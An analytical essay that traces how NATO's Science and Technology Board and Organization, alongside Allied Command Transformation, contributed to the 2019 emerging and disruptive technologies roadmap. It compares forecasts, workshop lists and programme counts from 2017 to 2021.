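# How NATO's Science and Technology Board and Organization shaped the 2019 Emerging and Disruptive Technologies roadmap

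## NATO's science bodies and how they choose and watch technologies

In October 2019, NATO defence ministers approved a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), NATO's name for the technology areas it expects to change military advantage. The ministers chose seven: space, data, artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy, hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound), quantum technologies and biotechnology. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, described the roadmap as a way to structure the alliance's work on these areas and to let member states consider what the technologies mean for deterrence, military capabilities, legal and ethical norms, and arms control.

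NATO has kept the roadmap classified. The names of its seven technologies are public because NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) printed them in a footnote to its *2021 Collaborative Programme of Work* (2021), the yearly brochure of its joint research. Most of what outsiders can learn about the scientists' part in the roadmap comes from the STO's own reports and briefings. The STO has an interest in looking influential, and outsiders cannot check its account against the roadmap. This section therefore begins with what NATO's science bodies can decide and what they can only advise on.

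### The board, its offices and the panels

The Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the NATO body through which member and partner nations carry out joint defence research. It took its present form in July 2012, when NATO merged an older research organization with its undersea research centre. The Science and Technology Board (STB) governs the STO. The board's members are senior defence-science officials from the nations, according to NATO STO's *CPoW 2024*.

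The STB governs the STO directly but has weaker powers over the rest of NATO's science. Its charter is to provide "unified governance" for all of it, and NATO's science and technology strategy says the board does this by setting objectives, issuing priorities and coordinating (NATO, 2018). Much of that wider science belongs to other bodies, such as Allied Command Transformation (ACT), which is responsible for adapting the alliance's forces to future needs and does its own forecasting. ACT and NATO's International Staff also worked on the roadmap, so the STB's authority over its own researchers did not give it authority over the roadmap's list of technologies.

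NATO's Chief Scientist chairs the board and is also the senior scientific adviser to the alliance's leaders, with an office at headquarters in Brussels. Bryan Wells took up the post in July 2019, three months before the ministers approved the roadmap. Steen Søndergaard, previously director of the Danish Defence Research Center, has held it since July 2025 (NATO STO, *Mr Steen Søndergaard*, 2025). The Chief Scientist is the most direct link between researchers and ministers because the same person chairs the board and briefs the Military Committee, the national armaments directors and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body.

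The board also oversees two more offices. The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation, in La Spezia, Italy, is a laboratory with its own scientists. The Collaboration Support Office, near Paris, does the administrative work for the network of other scientists, which Wells put at more than 6,000 in NATO STO's *2019 Highlights* (2020).

Those scientists work through six technical panels and one modelling and simulation group (together, "the panels" from here on). The six cover vehicles, human factors and medicine, information systems, systems analysis, systems concepts, and sensors. National volunteers lead them part-time, on top of their ordinary jobs. AI had no panel of its own. The vehicle panel had a workshop on AI in the cockpits of unmanned aircraft, for example, while the human factors panel had a group on keeping meaningful human control over AI systems. (The STO regrouped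 the panels into nine committees in July 2026.)

The STO's forecasting work rests on its 2012 charter. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020), the organization's second public forecast, written by two members of the Chief Scientist's office, quotes the relevant clause as the source of its mandate. The clause requires the STO to advise NATO and national leaders on significant scientific issues, including "the identification of emerging technologies" and an assessment of their impact on defence and security. It does not give the STO the power to choose which technologies NATO will pursue.

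### From an idea to an approved project

An idea for STO research may come from a NATO body, a panel member, or a scientist or engineer in any participating nation, but at least four nations must support it before work can begin. If a panel is unsure whether a topic is feasible, it can propose an exploratory team and ask the nations whether they will take part and commit resources. If they agree, the team studies the idea and writes a formal proposal. Ideas with strong support can skip this stage.

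Each panel usually meets twice a year, in spring and autumn, and must approve proposals unanimously. A proposal then goes to the STB under what NATO calls a silence procedure, which means it is approved unless a board member objects within two weeks. By NATO STO's count, about thirty projects pass this way after a typical spring round. The board also uses the procedure for other business. NATO Science & Technology Board's *Establishing the Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts* (2024), for example, went out on 12 November with silence due to end on 27 November. Once approved, a research task group, the most common kind of project, can run for up to three years. The panels also run shorter formats, such as workshops and quick-reaction specialist teams, and a few long-term studies that look ten to twenty years ahead.

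A project can be refused at every stage of this procedure, and nobody can order one to begin. Even if ministers put quantum technology on a list, no panel work starts until four nations volunteer, and one objection on the panel is enough to stop them. The programme is only partly bottom-up, since the brochure describes guidance from above as well as proposals from below. But NATO STO is clear that the nations, acting through the STB, "remain the collective authority".

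The ministers who approved the roadmap also employ many of the people who sit on the board and the panels. A minister who takes the roadmap's list seriously can push national laboratories towards it, and four such ministers could get a project started. This influence would be real but slow, and because it would pass through national governments, the STO's papers are unlikely to show it. Task groups already at work in October 2019 had their subjects fixed for up to three years, so the list could at first affect only new proposals or the labels put on old ones.

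### The priorities of 2017

The STB adopted its own science and technology priorities in 2017, before the ministers drew up their list. The priorities covered ten areas, divided into 42 specific research aims called Targets of Emphasis. NATO explained in 2018 that the board based the priorities partly on military requirements from NATO's defence planning and partly on opportunities created by new science.

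Autonomy was one of the ten areas. Reding and Eaton show three targets under it: artificial intelligence, mission autonomous systems, and teaming between humans and autonomous machines. The nations had therefore agreed on both AI and autonomy as research priorities two years before the ministers named them, though they treated AI as part of autonomy. The targets also covered data and hypersonics, through big data and hypersonic platforms. Space, quantum technology and biotechnology did not appear by name in the same summary of the targets, so the ministers probably did not simply copy the STB's priorities. The two lists match closely on AI and autonomy, but that is not enough to establish who took the idea from whom.

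Reding and Eaton wrote that the targets "do not naturally align" with the EDTs, so they had to invent a layer of "focus areas" to connect the two lists. This layer links AI to nine targets in five of the ten target areas, from signal processing to human decision making. It links autonomy to targets including one in the precision weapons area on rules of engagement and their legal and ethical implications.

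The panels can use the targets either to inspire new projects or to check that a project they already have in mind fits the priorities. The second use makes it hard to tell on paper whether a target prompted a project. A group working on machine learning may exist because the STB made AI a target, or its members may have wanted to do the work anyway and found the matching target afterwards.

### Watch Cards and Horizon Scans

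The panels are mainly responsible for spotting new technologies. Thomas Killion, Wells's predecessor as Chief Scientist, explained in NATO STO's *Tech Trends Report 2017* (2017) that the STB had asked the panels to keep track of potentially disruptive technologies. For several years their experts had been writing Technology Watch Cards. Each card is a short assessment of how mature one technology is and what it might do for NATO's forces and for an adversary's. The panels revise the cards as new information comes in. Reding and Eaton drew on almost 100 cards as they stood in February 2019, eight months before the roadmap.

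The cards warn political and military leaders about what is coming and help the panels focus their studies on the areas that matter most. *Technology Trend Roadmap for Modelling & Simulation* (Rother, 2018), a briefing on the modelling group's share of the work, shows this process as a loop. Panels and task groups contribute to the watch, the Chief Scientist leads it and reports on it every year, and the results then influence the panels' programmes.

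The trouble with such a loop is that it begins and ends with the same people. Rother's team ran into this problem when it asked experts which trends would matter most for military simulation. Open questions didn't help much, because experts tended to name their own fields. The team therefore built a grid of 570 boxes, setting 19 trends against six kinds of simulation technology and five uses, such as training and procurement. The experts paid more attention to the boxes at the top left than to those at the bottom right, and their ratings were biased towards their own education and line of work. Some wrote text where others used colour codes. The team gave up on scoring each box and made a heat map of where interest clustered. AI and machine learning were both among the five trends most in need of research, but the results carried a printed warning about "poor statistics".

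This was one group rating trends for its own purposes rather than writing cards, and other panels may have done better. But the cards are likely to have the same bias, because the person who knows a technology well enough to assess it often wants a project on it.

The STO can also commission a von Kármán Horizon Scan of a fast-moving field. The scan is named after Theodore von Kármán, who founded NATO's first aerospace research group in 1952. Leading scientists and experienced senior officers review the field together and write for senior leaders about the state of the research, the outlook for the next ten years, the relevance to armed forces and where investment might pay off. Reding and Eaton say a scan usually takes two to six months, while NATO STO's 2021 brochure says about a year. The scans may have become slower, or the earlier figure may have been optimistic.

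Reding and Eaton name scans on laser weapons, quantum technologies and optical 3D imaging, but none on AI. A scan on AI appears only in a later volume of NATO STO highlights. If the panels' forecasts helped put AI on the ministers' list, they more likely did so through the cards than through the scans.

### What the STO means by its terms

Reding and Eaton define emerging and disruptive technologies by what they expect to happen between 2020 and 2040. They call a technology emerging if they expect it to mature in that period and it either is not yet widely used or has unclear effects on the alliance. They call a technology disruptive if they expect it to have a major, perhaps revolutionary, effect on NATO's defence, security or internal workings in the same period. A technology can meet either definition without meeting the other.

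Other NATO documents use "disruptive" differently. NATO borrowed the idea from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who wrote about innovations that displace established firms. In the military version, a disruptive technology transforms capabilities and shifts the balance of force. In the 2019 highlights, NATO STO called disruption "a surprising change that creates a competitive (dis)advantage". It added that the effect depends on the user's intent and creativity, and that low technology can produce it too. By this definition, an official list drawn up in advance can at best identify the fields where surprises seem likely.

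In its 2017 trends report, NATO STO defined AI as the ability of machines to match humans in learning, reasoning, planning and acting in complex environments. In practice, the organization counted much simpler programs as AI. For example, its maritime centre was soon reporting on deep learning to help find naval mines, which would hardly meet the 2017 definition.

Reding and Eaton describe autonomy in terms of AI-enabled systems "capable of some level of autonomous decision making", whether robots, vehicles or software agents. The wording is partly circular, and "some level" covers a wide range of systems. It also makes autonomy depend on AI, whereas the 2017 priorities had treated AI as part of autonomy. In its 2019 highlights, NATO STO treated data, AI and autonomy as a single cluster running from basic science to application. A project on drones that learn could count as AI, autonomy or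 both.

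## How AI and autonomy came to be named, 2017 to 2019

### The forecast of 2017

In August 2017, a little over two years before ministers approved the roadmap, the STO published its first public forecast, the Tech Trends Report. To prepare it, the STO's panels reviewed and updated their Technology Watch Cards. The STO then grouped cards on similar subjects into 12 trends, wrote a page on each using the cards and published literature, and sorted the trends by how soon each seemed likely to have its greatest effect on military operations. Panel experts reviewed the work at every step.

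The STO borrowed its three time bands from NATO's defence planners. It put five trends in the nearest band, less than six years away: additive manufacturing (3D printing), "everywhere computing", predictive analytics, social media and unmanned air vehicles. It put advanced materials, mixed reality and cheap, widespread sensors in the middle band, six to twenty years away. AI went in the most distant band, more than twenty years away, along with hypersonic vehicles, control of the electromagnetic spectrum, and "soldier systems" such as exoskeletons and performance-enhancing drugs.

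That looks like a poor guess about AI given what ministers did two years later, mostly because of how the STO defined the term. It defined AI as machines that match humans, so it filed much of the AI that already existed under other headings. For example, it put machine learning that finds hidden connections in large, disorganized collections of data under predictive analytics, which is in the nearest band.

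The report splits autonomy in a similar way. Unmanned aircraft are in the nearest band, though the STO expected them to be fully autonomous in the near term only for simple tasks, such as flying supplies to troops under specific instructions. The page on AI forecasts completely trusted autonomous systems in 15 to 20 years, which doesn't match the band that page is in. The full report makes a fair case for acting on AI soon, but a general or minister who read only the summary tables could easily have concluded that AI could wait.

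The STO warned readers to treat the dates with care, since one discovery might cut 20 years to 2 and an unexpected difficulty might do the reverse. The bands were loose. The hypersonics page puts the trend in the band beyond 20 years, even though it cites an American air force laboratory that expected prototype missiles by 2020.

The 12 trends were also never meant to cover everything. The STO included only technologies that fell within its panels' remit and suited international research. Space has no entry of its own, and quantum technology is covered in the pages on computing, sensors and the electromagnetic spectrum, but this does not show that the scientists thought little of either. The report was hard to use as a research guide even inside the STO. Rother wrote that it was difficult to tell from a trend's general description what the next research steps should be. This is why the modelling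 group looked for its own method.

### The themes and ACT's request

The STO had treated AI as urgent a few months before it published this forecast. In spring 2017 it identified three "themes" on which NATO should do more research: autonomy, AI and big data for military decision making, and operations in contested cities. Each theme was a military ability that nations needed and that cut across the panels' subjects, and each had a mentor to oversee the work.

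The idea for the second theme may have come from outside the STO. In *NATO Science and Technology Organisation conference Bordeaux* (2018), General Denis Mercier, then the commander of ACT, reminded the STO's scientists that ACT had "expressed its needs" to them the year before on big data and AI to improve military decisions, which is almost the title of the theme. He gave no month, so the request may have come before the theme, after it, or out of the same conversations. But Pavel Zuna, who directed the STO's Collaboration Support Office, later wrote in the preface to NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work and Budget for Year 2019* (2019) that the STO had changed how it built its programme "to meet externally driven conditions". The remark comes just before he introduces the themes and is consistent with an outside request.

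Mercier was certainly pressing the subject elsewhere. Delaporte (2018), in *The Allied Transformation Command*, reported his view that the key issue was how far to bring AI into military digital systems. ACT had its own "Autonomy project" on this question, because he was not convinced that every nation would accept the same level of AI. His colleague François du Cluzel told Delaporte that AI was a means to autonomy, and that nobody could envision autonomy without it. In March 2018 Mercier took the subject to a meeting of the North Atlantic Council and the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, in Genval, Belgium. Mercier (2018), in *SACT's opening remarks to the NAC/MC Away Day*, said that disruptive technologies could change the nature of warfare, and gave cyber-attacks as an example. Two months later, NATO Allied Command Transformation's framework for future operations, *FFAO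 2018* (2018), described AI as a "game-changer".

### Two workshops and a first roadmap

The STO held two unclassified workshops in 2018 to identify technologies likely to disrupt the alliance, with strong support from ACT and NATO's communications agency. Scientists and military staff from NATO and partner countries compared national views and worked from public sources. Reding and Eaton list the ten areas the participants chose: applications of AI, autonomous systems and ways to counter them, computing superiority, assured connectivity, sensors, space, energy, manufacturing, new weapons, and human enhancement. The participants also added ethics, culture and the environment as broader themes.

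The workshops asked about *applications* of AI, which avoided the problem with the 2017 definition because participants could call AI disruptive before machines equalled people. The workshops also treated AI and autonomy separately, as the ministers later did, whereas the STB's research priorities had made AI one part of autonomy. Because ACT helped with the workshops, their results are weak evidence of what the scientists would have chosen alone.

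ACT was meanwhile writing a roadmap. In June 2018 it gave the Military Committee a document called the Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Roadmap, sixteen months before ministers approved one of the same name. The fullest public description is in JALLC's *NTE18 Magazine*, the record of a conference that ACT's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre held that October. Vice Admiral Paul Bennett, ACT's chief of staff, told the conference that the roadmap had the attention of both the Council and the Military Committee. He listed four things that its programme would demonstrate:

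- data science applied to public information, to judge the effects of military action
- regional studies using data analysis, in partnership with industry
- a logistics base built around autonomous vehicles, at a major exercise
- AI in one of NATO's core capability projects

Shalal (2018) reported in *NATO looks to startups, disruptive tech to conquer emerging threats* that ACT had displayed more than 21 "disruptive" projects during exercises in Norway that autumn.

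It is unclear how ACT's roadmap relates to the ministers' roadmap. ACT described its version as a way to learn from quick demonstrations in realistic conditions. The ministers' version, as NATO describes it, also covers deterrence, law, ethics and arms control, which field trials are unlikely to settle. The later document probably grew out of the earlier one and became more political, but NATO has published neither text. ACT had at least raised data, autonomous vehicles and AI with NATO's military leadership under this title more than a year before the ministers decided.

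### The programme of February 2019

The STO's 2019 programme, issued on 20 February, best shows its research just before the drafting began. Zuna counted 44 activities under autonomy, 40 under big data and AI for decisions, and 22 under urban operations. He estimated that the themes made up roughly 30% of the programme.

The three figures add up to 106, but some activities appear under two themes. For example, a project on deep learning for cyber defence counts towards both autonomy and AI. The lists at the back of the programme contain about 96 separate activities, which is indeed about 30% of the total of 323 (247 approved activities and 76 exploratory teams).

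Some of the entries that the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) lists under autonomy are plainly about it, such as the groups on autonomous cyber defence agents, on trust between humans and machines, and on keeping a human in the loop when AI makes decisions. The same list includes projects on military mental health, on reducing the use of live tissue in medical training, and on the effect of radio-frequency weapons on combustion engines. Each of these may involve an autonomous system, but the figure of 44 probably overstates how much work on autonomy the STO was doing, and it would be risky to use it as a measure of the scientists' commitment.

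Zuna also singled out four technologies "that could change the security landscape": hypersonic vehicles, quantum sciences, additive manufacturing and synthetic biology. He said the STO's network of scientists had identified them through its technology watch and demonstrations.

### From the June meeting to the London summit

Defence ministers met in Brussels on 26 and 27 June 2019. New technologies and the risk of their misuse topped the first day's agenda, according to the Slovak Ministry of Defence's *NATO Defence Ministers discuss the potential and risks of new technologies* (2019). The Slovak minister, Peter Gajdoš, spoke of threats from the "growing autonomy" of these technologies. The European Union's foreign policy chief and partners from Finland and Sweden joined the discussion. General André Lanata, Mercier's successor at ACT, addressed the meeting on innovation and disruptive technologies.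 NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Defence Ministers Meeting* (2019) adds that ministers also approved NATO's first overall space policy, after many months of work by ACT.

Drafting followed, and Reding and Eaton say that ACT, the STO and the Emerging Security Challenges Division of NATO's International Staff, the civilian staff at headquarters, then "engaged in a vigorous debate" about emerging and disruptive technologies. They date the debate from a ministers' meeting in July, which is almost certainly a slip for the June one, so it lasted at most about four months. They do not say who proposed which technology or what the bodies disagreed about.

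Other parts of NATO were working on the subject in the same months. On 17 and 18 September the Science for Peace and Security Programme, which is separate from the STO, held a workshop in Leuven to take stock of its work on advanced technologies. Beten, Palestini and colleagues write in *Advanced Technologies at NATO* that understanding these technologies is a priority for both the alliance and the programme.

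On 1 October, a few weeks before the ministers met, ACT's commander, Lanata, hosted the Council and the Military Committee at Genval, where his predecessor had raised the subject eighteen months earlier. He had a chance there to put his case to the alliance's ambassadors and senior officers. Stoltenberg told them that how NATO understood, adopted and implemented the new technologies would "largely determine our future security". NATO connected the meeting to its leaders' 2018 summit promise to improve the alliance's intelligence, planning and decision-making.

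Ministers met again in late October. In the government news story *Defence Secretary meets NATO allies to discuss security challenges* (2019), Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, said they had discussed AI and hypersonic missiles. The story does not mention a roadmap. NATO (2019) announced the approval the next month in a brochure about its own reforms, with the statement of purpose that the STO's reports have repeated since. The brochure names only AI, autonomy and hypersonic systems as examples, and doesn't rank the technologies or explain how they were chosen.

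Leaders endorsed the roadmap in London that December. Their declaration said that the alliance was "addressing the breadth and scale of new technologies", but did not mention the roadmap or name any technology. A later timeline, NATO's *Innovation and technology*, dates the agreement to the leaders' meeting and omits the ministers' approval in October. It also lists the seventh area as "biotechnology and human enhancement technologies", which is broader than the STO's wording at the time, "biotechnologies".

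The STB's public task was then to ensure that the STO reported on trends in the seven areas. The STO promised a systematic assessment of their maturity and military effects by the first quarter of 2020. Reding and Eaton, who wrote the assessment, described it as context for work that would "underpin the development" of the roadmap. Ministers had therefore approved the list of seven areas before the STO published its full assessment, although much of the underlying work already existed.

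### The lists side by side

The table compares the final seven areas, and four that ministers left out, with the STO's earlier lists. Some matches required judgement because the lists' categories vary greatly in breadth.

| Area | STO forecast, 2017 | STO workshops, 2018 | STO programme, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Own trend, over 20 years away | Applications of AI | Theme, with big data |
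| Autonomy | Unmanned air vehicles, under 6 years | Autonomous systems and countermeasures | Theme |
| Data | Predictive analytics, under 6 years | Perhaps within computing superiority | Theme, with AI |
| Hypersonics | Own trend, over 20 years away | Perhaps within new weapons | Named in preface |
| Quantum technologies | Scattered across other trends | Perhaps within computing superiority | Named in preface |
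| Biotechnology | Parts of materials and soldier systems | Partly, as human capability enhancement | Synthetic biology named in preface |
| Space | No trend | Space | Individual projects only |
| *Left out:* manufacturing | Additive manufacturing, under 6 years | Manufacturing | Named in preface |
| *Left out:* sensors | Own trend, 6 to 20 years | Sensors | Individual projects only |
| *Left out:* energy | No trend | Energy | Individual projects only |
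| *Left out:* connectivity | Partly, as everywhere computing | Assured connectivity | Individual projects only |

The February 2019 programme matches the final list most closely. Six of the seven areas appear in its themes or among Zuna's four technologies. Space does not, although the programme included meetings on small satellites and on the place of space in NATO operations. The 2017 forecast and the 2018 workshops each match about four of the seven areas, clearly or partly.

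The STO still considered sensors and connectivity after they were left off the ministers' list. Reding and Eaton placed both under data when they divided the ministers' technologies into focus areas. The ministers, or their drafters, may also have seen them as parts of larger areas. Manufacturing's absence is harder to explain this way, because it does not clearly belong under any of the seven technologies, though it appears in all three of the STO's lists.

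### Did the STO influence the choice?

Reding and Eaton claim only that the work behind their report "informed, and was in turn informed by" the debate and the roadmap. The influence on their report is easy to confirm, because the STO had picked out its own set of disruptive areas and later merged it with the ministers' categories. The published report has one chapter for each of the seven categories, and space is the only one of the workshops' ten headings that it kept unchanged.

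The first half is harder to test. The STO took part in the debate, and its February 2019 programme covered most of the final seven technologies. But that programme appeared eight months after ACT had sent its own roadmap to the Military Committee, and one of the programme's three themes closely matches a request from ACT. ACT's 2015 technology survey, as summarised by Reding and Eaton, had also identified biotechnology, robotics, information technology, materials, energy, and space and hypersonic systems. Three of the final seven were therefore on an ACT list two years before the STO's first public forecast.

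National governments had lists too. In January 2018 the United States published a summary of its National Defense Strategy that named big data analytics, AI, autonomy, hypersonics and biotechnology among the technologies it would need to win future wars. The alliance's most powerful member had named five of the seven. The STO also drew on national research programmes for its forecasting, so an idea could reach ministers directly from a national capital, through the STO, or both. The overlap between the lists is therefore weak evidence of where any one of them came from.

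The areas where the lists disagree are more useful for judging the STO's influence. Manufacturing is evidence against it. The STO's scientists had named manufacturing three times, but ministers left it out. Reding and Eaton then put it back in their own report as part of an eighth area, materials, which they justified by the STO's foresight work. ACT and the International Staff probably had more influence than the panels on the inclusion of space, because ministers had just approved a space policy when the drafting began. The STO's influence is most plausible for quantum technology, which appears neither in Reding and Eaton's summary of ACT's 2015 survey nor in the American list. Zuna had singled it out in February 2019, but Bennett had already mentioned it at ACT's conference in October 2018.

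AI and autonomy can't serve as such a test, because everyone had named them. NATO STO could fairly say in its 2019 highlights that data, AI and autonomy had been "at the heart" of its programmes for some time, and ACT could say much the same of its demonstrations. Both bodies took part in the drafting, and their accounts give their own work a prominent place. Ministers would probably have named AI and autonomy without the STO, but it very likely helped to make both familiar inside NATO, and its existing projects would have reassured ministers that the alliance had scientists to work on them.

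## What changed in the programme of work, 2019 to 2021

In its highlights for 2019, the STO responded to the ministers' list by saying that, under the STB's guidance, it would "shape its programmes to focus on the identified EDTs" in 2020. Its review of earlier work found that well over 40% of the 855 projects it had run since 2014 were already directly related to the seven technologies. It also promised to keep its research balanced and to watch existing projects for signs of other disruptive uses.

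NATO STO's *2020 Highlights* reports the promise as kept, in almost the same words, and adds that the organization had "redoubled its efforts" on the technologies. The yearly project lists allow a partial check on that.

### The forecast of March 2020

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, which replaced the 2017 forecast, was the first assessment to follow the roadmap. Reding and Eaton judged data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics to be mainly disruptive, with serious effects on military capabilities either under way or expected within 5 to 10 years. They classed quantum technologies, biotechnology and materials as emergent, with effects expected in 10 to 20 years. Materials was the STO's own addition, which ministers later adopted.

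Reding and Eaton expected most disruption to come from combinations of technologies, and AI appears in three of the six they list. In one, cheap, widely distributed sensors send data to AI, which works alongside autonomous machines and helps commanders make better decisions than their opponents. In the other two, AI and large datasets help scientists design drugs and new materials.

Much of the difference between the new forecast and the STO's 2017 forecast, which put AI more than twenty years away, comes from what each measured. The 2017 date was for machines that match humans, whereas Reding and Eaton wrote about a field with a long history of supporting technology, some of which was already changing military work. The time bands also differ. The earlier forecast sorted trends by when each would have its *greatest* effect, while the later one estimated when *significant* effects would arrive,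 up to 2040. Both forecasts would be right about a technology that began to disrupt armed forces in 2025 and had its greatest effect in 2045.

As a rough check, hypersonics also moved from beyond 20 years to within 10, as AI did, although nobody had redefined hypersonic flight in the meantime. The change of question therefore probably explains a good part of the shift in both cases. The experts may also have become more optimistic about AI between 2017 and 2019, but it isn't possible to tell from the two reports by how much.

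It is unclear how far the STO meant this forecast to steer research. Mircea Geoană, NATO's Deputy Secretary General, launched it in May 2020, saying "It will guide research at NATO and our Allies". Reding and Eaton also wanted it to focus the alliance's science, but they warned readers not to take their discussion of future military uses as a sign of NATO's current or future research.

### From broad areas to projects

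AI is too broad a topic for a panel's three-year proposal. Reding and Eaton connected the technologies to the STB's Targets of Emphasis through narrower focus areas, three for AI and four for autonomy. In principle, a panel could use these to get from the ministers' list to a single project.

One such route leads from AI, through a focus area called human-machine symbiosis (people and AI systems working closely together), to the human factors panel. By January 2021 the panel had a workshop and a research task group on "meaningful human control" of AI-based systems, which means, roughly, that people understand and direct a system well enough to answer for what it does. NATO STO listed both projects under AI and under autonomy in its 2021 programme, and they fit the ministers' concern with legal and ethical norms very well.

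In February 2019, the NATO Science and Technology Organization already listed an exploratory team called "Meaningful Human Control Over AI-based Systems" under its autonomy theme. Scientists were therefore exploring the subject at least eight months before ministers approved the roadmap, and a year before the forecast with its focus areas came out. The idea did not come from the roadmap, though the roadmap may have made it easier for the team to become a full task group.

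Other AI projects have the same history. The February 2019 programme includes exploratory teams on machine learning for wide-area surveillance and for radar, and both had become task groups with the same titles by 2021. A team on autonomous medical systems for evacuating the wounded seems to have grown into a task group on autonomous casualty evacuation. NATO STO's *Technical Reports 2021* summarises a report on AI and big data for military decisions that came out after the roadmap but belongs to the theme the STO launched in 2017. The STO's later review of its AI research, in the *NATO Chief Scientist Report*, starts in 2010.

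### The exercise of February 2021

In February 2021 the STO ran an online table-top exercise to try to connect technologies to research needs. More than 180 people from the STO, other parts of NATO and the European Union's military staff took part, according to the STO's 2021 highlights. Over two afternoons, sixteen groups considered what 27 technologies might do in four scenarios. Each group worked through the phases of one scenario's campaign. The scenarios reflected NATO's three core tasks of collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security.

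The STO's yearly planning workshop followed, with two days of discussion. Participants compared the game's findings with the 2021 programme and looked for gaps and opportunities. The STO had also planned to use the workshop to define new focus areas and draw up an overview of several years of research on the technologies.

Trust and explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow, came up in the results, but the panels had already taken up both subjects. In 2019 they started a task group on robustness and accountability in machine learning and planned a meeting on trust between humans and machines. A workshop called "Rescue Systems for Broken Trust" was on the 2021 programme before anyone played the game. The Chief Scientist's review of AI research also recommends explainable systems.

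The results also showed that nations were reluctant to share work on defence against adversaries' use of the technologies. This finding matters more for the roadmap, because no project starts without four willing nations. A subject could be very important to ministers and still be missing from the programme because the nations that knew most about it kept their work to themselves. Gaps in the programme are therefore a poor guide to what nations thought unimportant. The reluctance was not total, since the panels had groups on defeating small, slow, low-flying aircraft and on detecting drones.

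The exercise came too late to affect the 2021 programme, which the STO had drawn up by 1 January. It fed into the strategy for carrying out the roadmap, and between May and July the STB held eight online sessions to review the work of the panels and the maritime centre. Any effect on the choice of projects would have begun to appear in 2022. More than a year after ministers approved the list, the STO was still working out how to plan around it. The STB's formal priorities from 2017 were also still in force, with an update due in 2021.

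### Counting the projects

The 2019 programme sorts its projects by the three themes of 2017, and the 2021 programme sorts them by the ministers' seven technologies plus materials. The table compares the main figures. The last three rows are counts of the entries in the STO's own lists, and for 2019 they differ slightly from the totals in the programme's preface.

| | February 2019 | January 2021 |
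|---|---|---|
| Approved activities | 247 | 298 |
| Exploratory teams | 76 | 47 |
| Support office's budget | €6.06 million | €6.37 million |
| Listed under autonomy | 37, plus 8 teams | 45, plus 4 teams |
| Listed under AI alone | No separate list | 47, plus 6 teams |
| Listed under AI or big data | 29, plus 9 teams | 75, plus 10 teams |

The programme grew from 323 to 345 in total, as approved activities rose by 51 and exploratory teams fell by 29. Some of that growth may be delayed projects that stayed on the list when they should have finished. Research teams could not meet in person in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Zuna wrote in the preface to the 2021 programme that about a third of the work was running late.

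The budget is even less informative about priorities, because it pays for the support office, while the nations pay for the research itself. More than half of it goes on staff. The budget rose by about 5% over two years, which gave the office slightly more to spend on supporting projects but does not show which subjects the nations were funding.

### Why 30%, 40% and 50% are not a trend

The STO published several figures for the share of its work that concerned its priorities: roughly 30% in early 2019, well over 40% at the end of that year, and about 50% in 2020. These figures measure different things, so they do not establish a steady increase.

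The 30% is the share of the 2019 programme that fitted the three themes. One theme, operations in contested cities, is not on the ministers' list, and there was no theme for space, quantum technologies, hypersonics or biotechnology. The 40% covers the ministers' seven technologies, but it applies to every project since 2014, including the maritime centre's. Zuna gave the 50% for the 2020 programme, in the same brochure where NATO STO puts the share of "ongoing" activities at 44%. The 44% includes materials, and the 50% probably does too. The reason for the difference is unclear, though "approximately 50%" may just be a generous rounding.

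Many projects appear on more than one of the eight project lists in the 2021 programme, and one study of how technology could change future operations appears on all eight. If each activity is counted once, 133 of the 298 approved activities, or 45%, are on at least one list, which is very close to the STO's own figure of 44%. Eleven of the 133 are only on the materials list. Without them, the share for the ministers' seven technologies is 41%.

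That share is about the same as the one the STO reported for the years before the roadmap. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figure covers six years and includes the maritime centre. But if the STO had shifted its programme sharply towards the seven technologies during 2020, the share should have been noticeably higher by January 2021.

### New work or new labels?

Many activities on the 2021 list began before the roadmap, so new activities are a better test of whether it redirected the work than the programme as a whole. The STO listed 44 activities due to start in 2021, and 15 of them (34%) appear on at least one of the eight technology lists, compared with 46% of the activities carried over from earlier years. Four of the 14 exploratory teams due to start in 2021 are on the lists. If the roadmap had redirected the programme, the share would be higher among new activities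 than among those carried over.

The lists are untidy, however, which limits the test. A new symposium on AI, machine learning and big data for hybrid military operations is missing from both the AI list and the big data list. Projects that joined the programme after the spring meetings might have been different, and the pandemic may have discouraged nations from starting ambitious projects. Even with the symposium and one or two other doubtful cases added, the share would still be lower among new projects than among old ones.

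Much of the increase in AI and autonomy projects came from changes in how projects were classified. The 2019 theme covered AI and big data only as aids to military decisions, whereas the 2021 lists cover AI and data for any purpose, including designing warships and screening aircrew for heart disease. Some projects gained a label without changing their subject. A task group on drugs and devices to improve soldiers' thinking began in 2019 outside all three themes, but by 2021 it was listed under both AI and autonomy. A group writing a standard for predicting how vehicles cross rough ground also began outside the themes and was later listed under autonomy and big data. In other cases the new label corrected an oversight. The group on using drones in military searches had no theme in 2019, and autonomy is a reasonable label for it.

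Activities could also lose a label while still running. The 2019 autonomy list included a task group on the potential of unmanned systems for "Autonomous Operations". The group was still running in 2021, but the STO left it off that year's autonomy list, which did include several groups on countermeasures against heat-seeking missiles. Only seven of the 37 activities on the 2019 list were also on the 2021 list. Many of the others had ended, but the sorting was so loose that the rise from 37 to 45 activities doesn't show that the panels were doing more work on autonomy.

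The case that the programme actually changed direction is stronger outside AI and autonomy. The 2021 programme has five activities directly about hypersonics, including two new task groups on airflow at hypersonic speeds and a long-term study of the threat from hypersonic weapons. For space, the STO started work on a research plan in 2020 and added a task group on assessing risks in orbit in 2021. These new projects cover subjects that ministers had named and the 2017 themes had left out. But there are few of them, and Zuna had already singled out hypersonic vehicles in February 2019, so the roadmap may have strengthened an existing interest among the panels.

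Quantum technologies gained very little new work. The 2021 quantum list has five entries. Two are broad studies that also appear on most of the other lists. A third, a manual on testing aircraft wings for dangerous vibration in flight, is presumably there by mistake. A fourth, a symposium on quantum navigation, was already on the programme before the roadmap. Because the panels had so little quantum work under way, new research should have been most visible here if being named by ministers were enough to create it.

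The STB was dividing its attention between the technologies on the ministers' list and older military needs. In 2020 it endorsed a multi-year programme to help nations field military equipment faster, and it chose ground-based air and missile defence and simulation-based joint training as subjects for the first workshops. NATO STO described the programme as fully in line with the roadmap. Both subjects could use AI, but neither is on the list.

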